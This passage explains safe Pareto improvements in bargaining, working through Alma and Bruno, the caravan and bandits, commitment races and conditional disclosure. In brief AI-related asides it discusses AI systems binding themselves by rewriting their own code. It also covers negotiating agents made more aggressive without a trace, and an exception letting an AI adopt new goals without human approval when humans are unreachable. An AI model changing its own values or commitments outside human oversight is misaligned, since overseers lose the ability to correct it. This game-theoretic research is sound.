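The agreement makes clashes harmless but lowers both players' expected utility from 0.49 to 0.48. If they had gone on asking for 0.6 only a tenth of the time, it would have raised their expected utility to 0.495. (There are also equilibria in which one always asks for 0.6 and the other for 0.4, and there the agreement makes no difference.)

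Neither Alma nor Bruno has a reason to refuse to sign if refusing would not change the other's demand. Given Bruno's demand, signing leaves Alma 0.5 better off if they clash and no worse off if they don't. So each can be right to sign, although both would have been better off if nobody had thought of the agreement.

Players who expect to renegotiate may choose defaults with higher demands, and they could then do worse than if nobody could renegotiate. The results about renegotiation don't rule this out, because Proposition 2, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, covers only the choice to renegotiate with a given default.

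### Three conditions on demands

DiGiovanni distinguishes three ways in which demands can stay the same. Let **p** be the list of programs to which the parties apply an SPI *f*, and let *f*(**p**)ᵢ be party *i*'s program after the change. Let *d*(*q*) stand for the demands that a program *q* makes. Two more programs describe what party *i* would have done in other circumstances:

- *p*ᵢ(P) is the program *i* would have chosen if every other party *j* **had used** its original program *p*ⱼ instead of *f*(**p**)ⱼ.
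- *p*ᵢ(F) is the program *i* would have chosen if *i* **had believed** that every other party *j* would use *p*ⱼ instead of *f*(**p**)ⱼ.

The three conditions, each of which must hold for every party *i*, are then:

| Condition | Definition |
|---|---|
| Demand preservation | *d*(*f*(**p**)ᵢ) = *d*(*p*ᵢ) |
| Participation independence | Demand preservation, and *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(P) |
| Foreknowledge independence | Demand preservation, and *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(F) |

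DiGiovanni describes these as working definitions that he may revise, and he admits that *d* is not fully precise.

Demand preservation concerns only what the SPI does to a program once somebody has chosen it. The agreement not to sue satisfies it, because Alma asks for the same share whether or not she attaches the agreement to her demand. An SPI can also violate it. If Alma and Bruno agreed to raise each demand by half of whatever part of the contract was left unclaimed, neither would get less than before, but demands of 0.25 and 0.6 would become 0.325 and 0.675.

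DiGiovanni points out that other attempts to reduce conflict can raise demands, which makes conflict more likely, or lower them, which makes a party easier to exploit. An SPI that preserves demands avoids both dangers, he says, but only if we set aside how the prospect of the SPI affects the choice of the original demands. The other two conditions are about that choice, and the table applies them to three ways Alma could decide what to ask for.

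| How Alma decides | Demand if Bruno signs | Demand if he unexpectedly refuses | Demand if she knew beforehand that he would refuse | Participation independence | Foreknowledge independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores the agreement | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| She decides without seeing whether he signs, and expects him to | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| She waits to see whether he signs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No | No |

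In the second row, Bruno's refusal cannot affect Alma's demand because she doesn't know about it when she decides. This is why participation independence always holds for the renegotiation programs described earlier, whose owners choose them simultaneously. Foreknowledge independence fails there because Alma would have asked for less if she had expected a lawsuit after a clash.

### Why the other side might insist on them

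Bruno has a direct interest in participation independence. Suppose he is going to ask for 0.6 and has to decide whether to sign.

| How Alma decides | Bruno's payoff if he signs | Bruno's payoff if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She decides without seeing whether he signs, and expects him to | 0 | −0.5 |
| She waits to see whether he signs | 0 | 0.6 |

He refuses to sign if Alma waits to see what he does, because he would lose the contract by signing, but he signs if she has to decide without knowing. DiGiovanni's argument for participation independence generalizes this: a party that joins an SPI with somebody who satisfies the condition has a bargaining position no worse than if it had refused. DiGiovanni says that in the simultaneous program game, this condition and the assumptions about punishment are enough for each party to prefer the SPI.

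Bruno signs in the first row because he would otherwise get −0.5, but he would have got 0.6 if Alma had never heard of the agreement. The argument therefore does not show that he is glad the agreement exists. Alma would have to satisfy foreknowledge independence to protect him from the loss caused by her knowing about it.

DiGiovanni says the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is unclear, although some researchers who work on SPIs consider it important. He does mention one advantage, which concerns people who don't use SPIs. Suppose Alma expects Bruno to sign, but he refuses. She asks for 0.5, he asks for 0.6, and they sue each other, so both end up with −0.5. If she hadn't expected an SPI to make conflict harmless, she would have asked for 0.25 and got it, and he would have got 0.6.

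Alma can reduce this danger by allowing for the chance that Bruno will refuse, but she won't eliminate it. If she thinks he will sign with probability 0.8, whatever he asks for, her expected loss from a clash is 0.1 and she asks for 0.45, which still clashes with his demand of 0.6.

Participation independence therefore matters to somebody deciding whether to join an SPI already on offer, while foreknowledge independence matters more to somebody deciding whether to introduce SPIs at all. An example of the latter is a company that builds negotiating systems and doesn't want its systems to become more likely to end up in conflict with systems that can't use SPIs.

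### Would an expected-utility maximizer hold back?

If Alma is classically rational and has to choose her demand before she knows whether Bruno has signed, she automatically satisfies participation independence. If she can see whether he has signed, she does better by raising her demand when he has, so she violates it. She might promise beforehand not to raise it, since he won't sign otherwise, but the promise has to be binding.

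Foreknowledge independence usually requires a player to give up some expected utility. If Alma is sure that Bruno will sign, asking for 0.5 gives her an expected utility of 0.25, while asking for 0.25 gives her 0.1875. He can't see her demand before he signs, so asking for less doesn't make him more likely to sign. She would ask for less only if she could make a binding promise to do so and that promise would make him more likely to sign.

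Suppose he will certainly sign if she binds herself to ask for 0.25, and will sign with probability *r* if she doesn't. Suppose also that his demand doesn't depend on her promise. Without the promise, a clash reduces her utility by 0.5 × (1 − *r*) on average, so her best demand is (1 + *r*)/4 and her expected utility is (1 + *r*)²/16. This is less than the 0.1875 she expects with the promise if *r* is below about 0.73. So she should bind herself if she thinks there is more than about a 27 percent chance that he would otherwise refuse.

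But it is hard to see why Bruno would refuse if Alma chooses without seeing whether he has signed. His refusal would not lower her demand, and it would expose him to a lawsuit. Refusing helps him only if she finds out early enough to ask for less. He would like her to expect a refusal, and he could announce one, but he would still have a reason to sign in secret. If he could commit to refusing before she chose, she would ask for 0.25 and he would get his 0.6. A party that raises its demands whenever it expects an SPI therefore gives others a reason to commit in advance to refusing SPIs.

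In some disputes, demands stay the same without any promise. Suppose North considers only demands of 50 and 70, and South only 30 and 50. With their original beliefs, both already chose their higher demand when a clash meant war, and they would choose it again if a clash meant a lottery. An SPI also doesn't change the demand of a party that is certain what the other side will ask for and asks for the rest, but such a party doesn't expect to benefit from the SPI either.

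Whether an SPI raises demands also depends on its form. An agreement that only makes conflict less harmful changes how attractive a high demand is compared to a low one. A token game can instead improve every outcome by the same linear formula. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes one for a dispute over a seaway, in which a payoff of *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2. A strategy's expected utility likewise goes from *V* to 0.6*V* + 2, so the strategy that was best before is still best, provided that the player's beliefs about the other side have not changed. Since the same is true for the other side, neither has a reason to bargain harder.

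Alma and Bruno cannot use this solution, because a proportional improvement is possible only if every outcome they might reach by default leaves room for both to gain. Demands of 0.4 and 0.6 already use up the whole contract, so no SPI can give both of them more when they make those demands. Any SPI for them has to improve the outcome of a clash while leaving some agreements as they are, which makes higher demands relatively less risky.

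Alma could also hire an agent to set the demand, and cut his fee by 0.5 after a clash, even if nobody sues. If the agent shared her beliefs and was paid according to her payoffs in all other cases, he would ask for 0.25. The fee cut has the same effect as the false payoff in the Demand Game. But Alma still chooses the agent, and she may now prefer a more aggressive one.

### The caravan and the bandits

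In 2021, Vojtech Kovarik made this kind of temptation his main objection to SPIs. He argued that the usual account covers a single game and leaves out what the parties do before and around it. An SPI works fully as intended, he said, only if everybody acts outside that game as if SPIs did not exist.

He illustrates the assumption with a story. Several people have sent representatives to play a game and can no longer influence them. A "Surrogate Fairy", whose existence nobody suspected, then offers a contract that will replace some bad outcomes with better ones. Everybody can safely sign, because nobody chose a representative with the fairy in mind. If people know beforehand that she is coming, they may choose different representatives. DiGiovanni cites this objection as related to foreknowledge independence. He also connects foreknowledge independence with Baumann's idea that a surrogate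 goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive.

In Kovarik's main example, a merchant's caravan carries goods worth 10, and bandits can ambush it and demand a share. By default, the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in, which leaves each side with 3 after losses and the cost of food. If the caravan resists, the goods are destroyed and people on both sides get hurt. Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they had weapons. Fewer goods are then lost if the caravan gives in, and if it resists, it simply drives on.

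The merchant instructs the caravan before it leaves, and the bandit leader decides whether to use the SPI. The merchant's payoff comes first.

| Merchant's instruction | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the merchant does. But if they use it, the merchant does better by ordering the caravan to resist. In the only equilibrium, the caravan therefore resists unarmed bandits, who get −1 instead of their default 3. The SPI improves both sides' payoffs in each row of the table, but the bandits end up worse off because it leads the merchant to switch rows.

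If the bandits can become farmers for a payoff of 1, they will, and few people would object. But Kovarik also considers a version in which they are rangers who keep the forest free of monsters. If the rangers leave, the merchant does better to stop trading, so the merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1, whereas both got 3 before anyone thought of the SPI.

He finds different results in other settings. If many merchants and bandit groups meet at random and the more successful strategies spread, SPIs spread first, then resistance spreads, and then the bandits leave. No merchant has to plan this, because merchants who happen to send stubborn caravans do better and become more common. If the same parties meet repeatedly, they may be able to sustain an arrangement in which the caravan gives in to unarmed bandits, because the bandits can threaten to bring weapons next time. If the bandits can visibly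 commit before the merchant decides, they do best to refuse the SPI, since the merchant then orders the caravan to give in. Bruno would refuse the agreement for the same reason if he could bind himself before Alma chose.

Such adjustments may be very hard to detect. Somebody might tell an AI system to make itself more aggressive and leave no trace of the instruction, or start to prefer tougher negotiators without noticing. Kovarik says that SPIs will work as intended in some settings and not in others, and that one has to examine the wider setting to tell which.

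### Oesterheld's replies

Oesterheld replied in the comments that he and others who work on SPIs already knew about the assumption. He agreed that it matters, but thought it was easier to satisfy than Kovarik suggested. For example, if an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals will guide all its later decisions, so no one with the old goals is left to exploit the arrangement. In an isolated dispute, the parties may also have few other decisions to adjust.

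In Oesterheld's most detailed example, two people send lawyers to negotiate for them. Both sign a contract to pay their lawyers only according to the altered payoffs of the SPI. The lawyers may know that their clients don't really mind some of the outcomes that reduce the lawyers' fees, but they still have a reason to avoid those outcomes. If a client begs his lawyer never to give in, she has a reason to ignore him. Oesterheld acknowledged that a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer because of the SPI, but he thought many people would hire their usual lawyer and that it would be hard to find out how aggressive other lawyers were.

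Kovarik suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realize. He accepted that the example might work for rare disputes, where aggressive lawyers have had little opportunity to become more successful. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much freedom people have outside the contract, which depends on the case. A firm that goes to court every week, unlike a family dividing one estate, can learn which lawyers get the best results from a softer fallback.

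Another commenter suggested that the caravan could solve the problem alone by making the right commitment. The discussion that followed separated two promises:

1. The caravan will respond to unarmed bandits exactly as it responds to armed ones.
2. It will also resist only as often as it would have done if all bandits had to come armed.

The first promise still lets the merchant order the caravan to resist everybody. Suppose a fraction ε of the bandits still come armed. The merchant's expected payoff is 9(1 − ε) − 2ε from resisting and 4(1 − ε) + 3ε from giving in, so resisting is better whenever fewer than half of the bandits are armed. Under the second promise, the merchant cannot change the order in response to the SPI. Kovarik and the commenter agreed that the bandits should leave their weapons at home only if the caravan makes the second promise.

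Kovarik said he understood how somebody could make the first promise but had no idea how they could make the second. The merchant would have to know how the caravan would behave in a world without unarmed bandits, and that world might have a very different history. Alma's case is simpler because she can work out that she would have asked for 0.25. But Bruno would have to know her beliefs to check this, and she has a reason to claim she would have asked for 0.5 anyway.

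Several of Kovarik's other objections also depend on what happens outside the game. Someone who bargains repeatedly with the same people might reject a good SPI to convince them that they must offer a better one next time. He also asked why people don't seem to use SPIs already. One possible answer is that they do so without noticing, for instance when they shout at each other instead of fighting. He added that firms that agreed to soften their conflicts might violate antitrust law, since conflict between firms often benefits their customers. Oesterheld regarded some of the remaining points, such as the need to agree on which SPI to use, as limitations rather than objections, and compared them to a smallpox vaccine's failure to cure cancer.

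### Judging people by whether they use SPIs

To exploit the agreement, Alma only needs to know whether Bruno has signed it. If she demands 0.5 from anyone who uses SPIs and 0.25 from everyone else, she violates participation independence, and Bruno does better if he stops using SPIs.

The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues prevent this rise in demands. When two of them meet, each runs its default only against the other's default, so a default that checks whether its counterpart renegotiates finds a program that doesn't, and demands the lower share. If Alma wrote a program that made the check first, she would lose the fallback that made the higher demand attractive, as someone who punishes renegotiation does.

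People who don't use SPIs may also judge others only by whether they use SPIs, as in the objection from Faville and Finnveden. Whether they have a reason to bargain harder against SPI users depends on how those users behave as a group. Suppose Carla never uses SPIs. She knows what users and non-users typically ask for, but can't tell individuals within each group apart.

| What SPI users ask for | What non-users ask for | Carla's best demand from users | Carla's best demand from non-users |
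|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Carla bargains harder against users only in the last row, where they ask for less than non-users. In the first row, moral hazard leads users to demand more, which makes her more cautious. In the middle row, users satisfy foreknowledge independence and don't differ from non-users in any other way, so she learns nothing from knowing that somebody uses SPIs.

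Judging people as a group also weakens Alma's reason to hold back. Her promise to ask for only 0.25 was worth making because Bruno could verify it and might refuse to sign without it. If he looks only at how SPI users behave on average, her promise hardly affects his decision. She would bear the whole loss from asking for less, while all users would share any increase in trust. Each of them might then raise their demands, even if all of them would prefer a rule that stopped everyone from doing so.

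## Timing, correlated choices and verification

Bruno's decision to sign depended on whether Alma could see it before she set her demand. The renegotiation results avoid this problem because DiGiovanni and colleagues assume simultaneous choices, fixed beliefs and programs that can read each other exactly. Real parties may announce a commitment early, reason so similarly that one's choice is evidence of the other's, or have no way to inspect each other.

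### When one side can commit first

As with North and South, each side gains by visibly binding itself first. In the Scheduling Game, the player who commits first gets 3 and leaves the other with 1, and there is no conflict for an SPI to make less harmful. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who care only about the consequences of their choices and not about how their incentives came about. They give in to anyone who has already made a commitment, so each tries to commit first. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

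Going first in bargaining can differ from acting earlier in time. For example, a country that binds itself on Monday has no advantage over one that binds itself on Friday without having heard about the first country's commitment.

The race also makes it risky to delay. North expects South to ask for 30 with probability 0.7 and for 50 with probability 0.3. If North binds itself to 70 today, with war after a clash, it expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. If it first spends a month adding a lottery that South would accept in place of war, it expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 = 67, unless South binds itself in the meantime. If South would bind itself to 50, leaving North with 50, North should wait only if it thinks the chance of South binding itself first is below about 53 percent. If South would bind itself to 69, leaving North with 31, that chance must be below 25 percent.

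Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early makes even intelligent agents commit before they know enough to choose something more sensible. He also thinks AI systems may be more prone to such races than people are, because they could bind themselves by altering their own code and might be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is big. Fear of getting a reputation for weakness usually discourages people from giving in, though less so when the stakes are very high.

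### Whether an SPI survives a first move

According to DiGiovanni's research agenda, he and his colleagues found in unpublished work that the core argument for their results doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment. He adds that they still need to check this, since the order of moves intuitively changes the incentives. Others can't assess the argument until they publish it, but the Scheduling Game gives some idea of why it might hold.

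Player 1 announces "always Slot 1" along with a fallback in case player 2 does not give way. Player 2 may still be free to choose, or he may already have committed to Slot 2 without her knowing, using a program that would accept her fallback.

| Fallback she announces | His payoff from giving way | His payoff from holding out | Her payoff if he is free | Her payoff if he is already bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
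| None | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A 0.9 chance of meeting in Slot 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Slot 3 for certain | 1 | 1 | 3 or 1 | 1 |
| A coin flip between Slots 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

However likely player 2 is to be bound already, player 1 does better with a 0.9 chance of Slot 3 as the fallback than with no fallback, because a player 2 who is not yet bound still prefers to give way. So a first mover can have a reason to offer an SPI, provided that the SPI leaves the other side slightly worse off than conceding would.

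But the fallback also makes losing the race less harmful. Suppose player 2 must decide whether to bind himself to Slot 2 before knowing what she has done. If he waits, she will go first and he will get 1. If he binds himself, he gets 3 unless she is already bound. Without a fallback, he should bind himself if he thinks the probability that she is already bound is below 2/3. If he expects her to have the 0.9 fallback, he should do so at any probability below about 0.95. So although the offer is good for her given what he has done, people who expect such offers have more reason to rush to bind themselves.

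An early offer can also reveal private information. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave sequential play as an open question partly because a first mover's decision to use a renegotiation program could do this. For example, suppose North is either tough, and would fight rather than accept 50, or soft, and would back down. South can get 30 for certain by asking for 30. If it asks for 50, it gets 50 from a soft North and 10 from a tough one, so it should ask for 50 only if it thinks North is more likely soft than tough. Suppose it initially puts the probability that North is soft at 0.4. If soft countries are twice as likely as tough ones to propose a lottery, the proposal raises this probability to 0.57. South can then turn down the lottery and ask for 50. North ends up with 50 if it is soft and 30 if it is tough, instead of the 70 it would have got without proposing the lottery.

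### How an early commitment can rule out an SPI

If North commits to asking for 70 and fighting if South refuses, it can't later agree to a lottery. North can keep that option by making the same demand but committing to fight unless South has agreed to honour a lottery, though a player in a hurry is likely to write the simpler commitment. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) describes a simple kind of commitment from Nigel Howard's 1971 work, in which only one player at a time can respond to the other's action and the other has to fix an action outright. A player who has fixed an action can't take part in a conditional arrangement, however attractive.

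Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI systems bind themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war.

The disagreement could be small. Suppose two systems divide a resource, and the first system's payoff is its share *x* while the second's is √(1 − *x*). Both get nothing if they fight. Nash's solution maximizes *x*√(1 − *x*), which gives the first system a share of 0.667. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives it 0.618. If each system insisted on the solution that favors it, they would fight over about 5 percent of the resource because neither allowed for an honest disagreement about fairness.

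DiGiovanni describes how developers could unintentionally rule out SPIs. To keep an AI system from becoming misaligned, they might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everybody who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot check in with humans.

Parties can also commit to an SPI too late. DiGiovanni points out that waiting could rule out an SPI if it is harder to give others a reason to join once they have moved first. Waiting could also rule out a surrogate goal if, as Oesterheld thinks, it has to come before other commitments. It could therefore be sensible to settle the fallback early and leave the demand open, although a rival who settles its demand first will still have the first-mover advantage.

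### When a choice is evidence about the other side

The proof that renegotiating is optimal compares a program *p* with its renegotiation version *p*′ against each program *q* that the other player might have submitted. It then averages over *q* using the same beliefs for both. This is how *causal decision theory* evaluates options. It counts only what a choice brings about, and player 1's choice doesn't bring about player 2's if he chooses independently. *Evidential decision theory* also counts what a choice indicates. In symbols, with β for player 1's beliefs, the two theories assign a program the values

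causal: *V*(*p*) = Σ β(*q*) · *U*₁(*p*, *q*)

evidential: *V*(*p*) = Σ β(*q* | *p*) · *U*₁(*p*, *q*)

where β(*q* | *p*) is the probability she would assign to *q* on learning that she herself had submitted *p*.

The theories agree if her choice gives almost no evidence about his. Otherwise, *p*′ can do at least as well as *p* against every *q* and still have a lower evidential value, because choosing *p*′ may be evidence that she faces a less favorable *q*. The results therefore apply to players whose choices are practically uncorrelated and to players who ignore the correlation.

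If player 1 expects "always Slot 1" to make player 2 give way with probability 0.5, and expects him otherwise to settle the clash in Slot 3 if she is willing, then by causal reasoning the plain demand is worth 1.5 to her and the version with renegotiation is worth 2. But she may think that he reasons much as she does and that people who prepare a fallback tend to hold out. Her preparing a fallback would then be evidence that he will hold out. If he gives way with probability *g* when she prepares a fallback, renegotiating is worth 3*g* + (1 − *g*) = 1 + 2*g*. An evidential reasoner would refuse to renegotiate if *g* were below 0.25, because the plain demand would be worth more.

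Correlation can also favour SPIs. A causal reasoner who is sure the other side won't renegotiate is indifferent about whether to renegotiate herself, which is why DiGiovanni and colleagues needed a rule for breaking ties. An evidential reasoner might think that player 2 would probably renegotiate if she did and probably wouldn't if she didn't, which would give her a definite reason to renegotiate.

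Evidential reasoning may even reduce the temptation to demand more once conflict is harmless. Suppose Alma and Bruno have agreed not to sue, and each asks for 0.4 or 0.6. A causal Alma asks for 0.6 if she thinks Bruno will ask for 0.4 with probability above 0.8. An evential Alma considers how likely his demand is to match hers. If that probability is *m* whichever she chooses, asking for 0.6 is worth 0.6(1 − *m*) and asking for 0.4 is worth 0.5*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*). She does better asking for 0.4 if *m* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. But *m* is hard to estimate when the other party isn't nearly a copy of her, and a stranger who reasons differently could exploit her restraint.

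### Updateless agents

An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what the other side had done, even if giving in would now be better. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will bind himself to Slot 2 with probability 0.9 if her policy is to give in, and with probability 0.3 if her policy is to refuse. If he doesn't bind himself, she gets Slot 1. Giving in is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and refusing is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. She therefore refuses, even after seeing that he is bound and that refusing will get her nothing.

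So updateless agents can still clash, here with probability 0.3, and still have a use for SPIs. Adding the 0.9 chance of Slot 3 as a fallback raises player 1's value of refusing to 2.37 if player 2 behaves as before. If the fallback makes him more likely to bind himself, it is worth including only if the probability that he does so stays below about 0.43. Like a first mover, player 1 has to consider this effect because her policy influences anyone who can predict it.

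Some people have argued that updateless agents don't need commitments. DiGiovanni sets this argument aside and treats the decision to reason updatelessly as a commitment. Kokotajlo similarly compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thinks agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. He once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to anything.

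DiGiovanni leaves open how different views about decision theory affect the incentive to use SPIs. He also speculates that AI systems could make their commitments depend on the beliefs and decision theory that produced the other side's commitment. A system might then accept a fallback from someone being careful but refuse the same fallback from someone hoping to exploit it.

### Would it be enough never to give in?

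A classically rational hotel owner who has already received a threat gives up the licence, since she loses 4 by conceding and 10 by refusing. An updateless owner, or one who made a binding commitment beforehand, can refuse. The rival gains from threatening only if she concedes with probability above 1/3, so he has no reason to threaten her if he knows beforehand that she never concedes. She then expects to lose nothing, whereas with the surrogate goal in the earlier example she still lost 2.8 on average. It can therefore seem that anyone able to commit to an SPI should instead commit to never giving in to threats.

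The main reply is that the threatener may have committed himself while expecting a different policy. DiGiovanni's two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60 percent before either can verify what the other has done, and a threatener can make the same mistake. If he commits himself in the belief that the owner will concede, her refusal comes too late to deter him and she loses 10. If this happens with probability 0.1, she loses 1 on average by never conceding. That is still much less than the 4 she loses by always conceding if everyone who can threaten her does.

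A threatener can also commit without making any mistake. Suppose 60 percent of hotel owners give in, but he can't tell which ones will. Threatening all of them earns him 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 per hotel on average, so he does it even though he knows some owners will never pay.

A surrogate goal can help an owner even if her manager never concedes. Suppose the manager refuses every demand, whether the rival threatens a smear campaign or threatens to burn his own money. A rival who wrongly expects a concession might threaten to burn his money instead of smearing the owner. The manager refuses, the rival burns his money, and the owner loses nothing. For this to work, the rival must believe that the manager treats both threats alike without believing that the manager always refuses. A rival who has read the manager's instructions will know both, so he won't make a threat at all. Combining a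 surrogate goal with a policy of never conceding is therefore useful only against partly informed rivals, such as those who dismiss a refusal to pay because they think every target says the same.

"Never give in to threats" is also a much less clear policy when both sides are making demands. North may see South's demand for 50 as a threat of war, and South may see North's demand for 70 the same way. If both refuse to give in, they fight, much like the two systems with different ideas of bullying. In such disputes a firm policy helps cause the conflict, and SPIs remain useful for limiting the damage.

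### Checking what the other side would have done

Participation independence depends on whether Alma would demand less if Bruno refused to sign than if he signed. If he signs, he can't observe what she would have demanded otherwise. With his earlier payoffs (0 if he signs; if he refuses, 0.6 if she lowers her demand and −0.5 if she doesn't), he should sign only if he is at least 55 percent sure that she wouldn't have lowered it.

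In a program game, he can find out by running her program against a program that refuses. DiGiovanni calls this the ability to verify logical counterfactuals. Without it, he says, a party might worry that others will exploit its offer of a Pareto improvement. The repair to Algorithm 2 also needs this ability.

This is difficult to achieve outside the model. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several problems with commitments made through code, including that the other side may be unable to inspect all of it and that somebody may change it after the inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their source code or strategies, and that different ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible. Even complete and unaltered code might not be enough for Bruno if Alma picked her program after hearing that he was likely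 to sign. He could see how the program responds to a refusal, but not which program she would have picked if she hadn't heard that.

DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might make these checks easier. A party could give an AI system the goal and hand over the whole negotiation to it. The other side could then verify only that the system's goal had changed, since a system with the surrogate goal has its own reason not to demand too much. The other side would still have to check that nobody had fixed the system's demands beforehand.

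### Promises that others can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that are *ex post verifiable*, meaning that an observer can tell from what happens in the game whether the players kept them, without inspecting anybody's reasoning. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation can enforce such commitments. By contrast, the parliaments in the Demand Game had to convince each other that their commissions were really pursuing false payoffs, which is especially hard to show if the people deciding have a stake in the result.

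Their main example is the seaway dispute, in which melting ice has opened a passage between two countries. Each country can claim the disputed part or the whole seaway, and can do so with its navy or by announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is strictly dominated, so by default both claim only the disputed part. If both countries expect to win it, each expects a payoff close to 5. They can't settle on one outcome that gives them both this much, because no outcome gives them more than 7 between them. They can still agree to play a token game:

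1. Each country secretly writes down the claim it wants to make, and both reveal what they wrote.
2. A public lottery, with odds fixed in advance for each pair of claims, selects an outcome of the real game.
3. Both countries carry out their part of that outcome.

The lotteries can use outcomes that the countries would never reach by default. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the country using its navy gets 8 and the other loses 1.

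| What the countries write down | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | Lottery over real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 0.2 chance of (2, 2), 0.4 of (8, −1), 0.4 of (−1, 8) |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 chance of (8, −1), 1/3 of (−1, 8) |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 chance of (8, −1), 2/3 of (−1, 8) |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 1/2 chance of (2, 2), 1/2 of (−10, −10) |

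(The paper prints −5.5 for each country in the last row, but this doesn't fit the formula 0.6*v* + 2 that relates the two games.)

An observer can check the papers, the lottery and the movements of the navies, but not whether a country wrote down the claim it would have made in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead assume that players treat games of the same structure alike.

In two-player games, whether a token game with lotteries can improve on the default depends on which default payoff pairs are efficient. The token game must turn each player's payoff *v* into *mv* + *b*, with *m* above zero, and leave any efficient payoff pair unchanged. Any two different efficient pairs differ in both players' payoffs. If the players might reach both by default, each player's formula must leave two different payoffs unchanged, and only *v* itself does that. So if two or more of the default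 payoff pairs are efficient, no such token game is an SPI. If none is efficient, there is always one that is. If exactly one pair is efficient, the existence of an SPI depends on whether that pair gives the players their highest or lowest default payoffs.

This excludes many ordinary disputes, including North and South's and Alma and Bruno's. When an SPI of this kind exists, a computer can find it quickly. It can also search for the token game with the highest total expected payoff, using each player's own beliefs to calculate that player's expected payoff, though sometimes the players can only get arbitrarily close to the best total. Players who assign probabilities could use this search to choose among token games if they were willing to report their beliefs honestly.

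Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study *disarmament*, in which players promise not to take certain actions. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament that is an SPI is NP-complete. Checking whether a given disarmament is an SPI is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

In their last setting, the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. For example, a player might have planned to copy a public figure or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. If everyone can reveal their default, they can commit to replace each inefficient default outcome with a better one and keep the rest. As with Oesterheld and Conitzer's mock games, an SPI then exists whenever the default might be inefficient, and it is easy to find. North and South could use this method to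 replace only the clashes. If only one player can reveal her default, finding an SPI is NP-hard. Even when defaults can be revealed, a player who knows about the arrangement beforehand could choose a bolder public figure to copy.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

A party that reads another's program may still not learn the other's private information. Suppose North is equally likely to have a 0.95 or a 0.25 chance of winning a war, and only North knows which. A lottery at the average odds of 0.6 is worth 60 to North, but a strong North expects 95 − 30 = 65 from war and turns the lottery down. A weak North expects 25 − 30 = −5 from war. If it revealed its weakness, South could insist on the whole territory, and North would do better to accept 0 than to fight.

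*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies commitments to reveal private information only under certain conditions. In this dispute, North's program could disclose its army's strength only if South's program had committed to a lottery at the true odds. A strong North would then get 95 and South 5, whereas South would expect −25 from war. A weak North would get 25, which is 25 more than if it had revealed its weakness unconditionally. North would need a way to prove its army's strength, because otherwise it would always claim the better odds.

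DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a result about which outcomes can occur in equilibrium. It gives conditions under which players with such commitments can, without a mediator, reach outcomes that are efficient given everybody's private information. They also show how programs could carry out the disclosure so that each player, given what she knows, can gain at most a tiny amount by switching to another program. Efficient outcomes can therefore be equilibria, but players with mistaken beliefs about each other may not reach one. In the example, South might bind itself to even odds instead of the true ones, and North's program would then reveal nothing.
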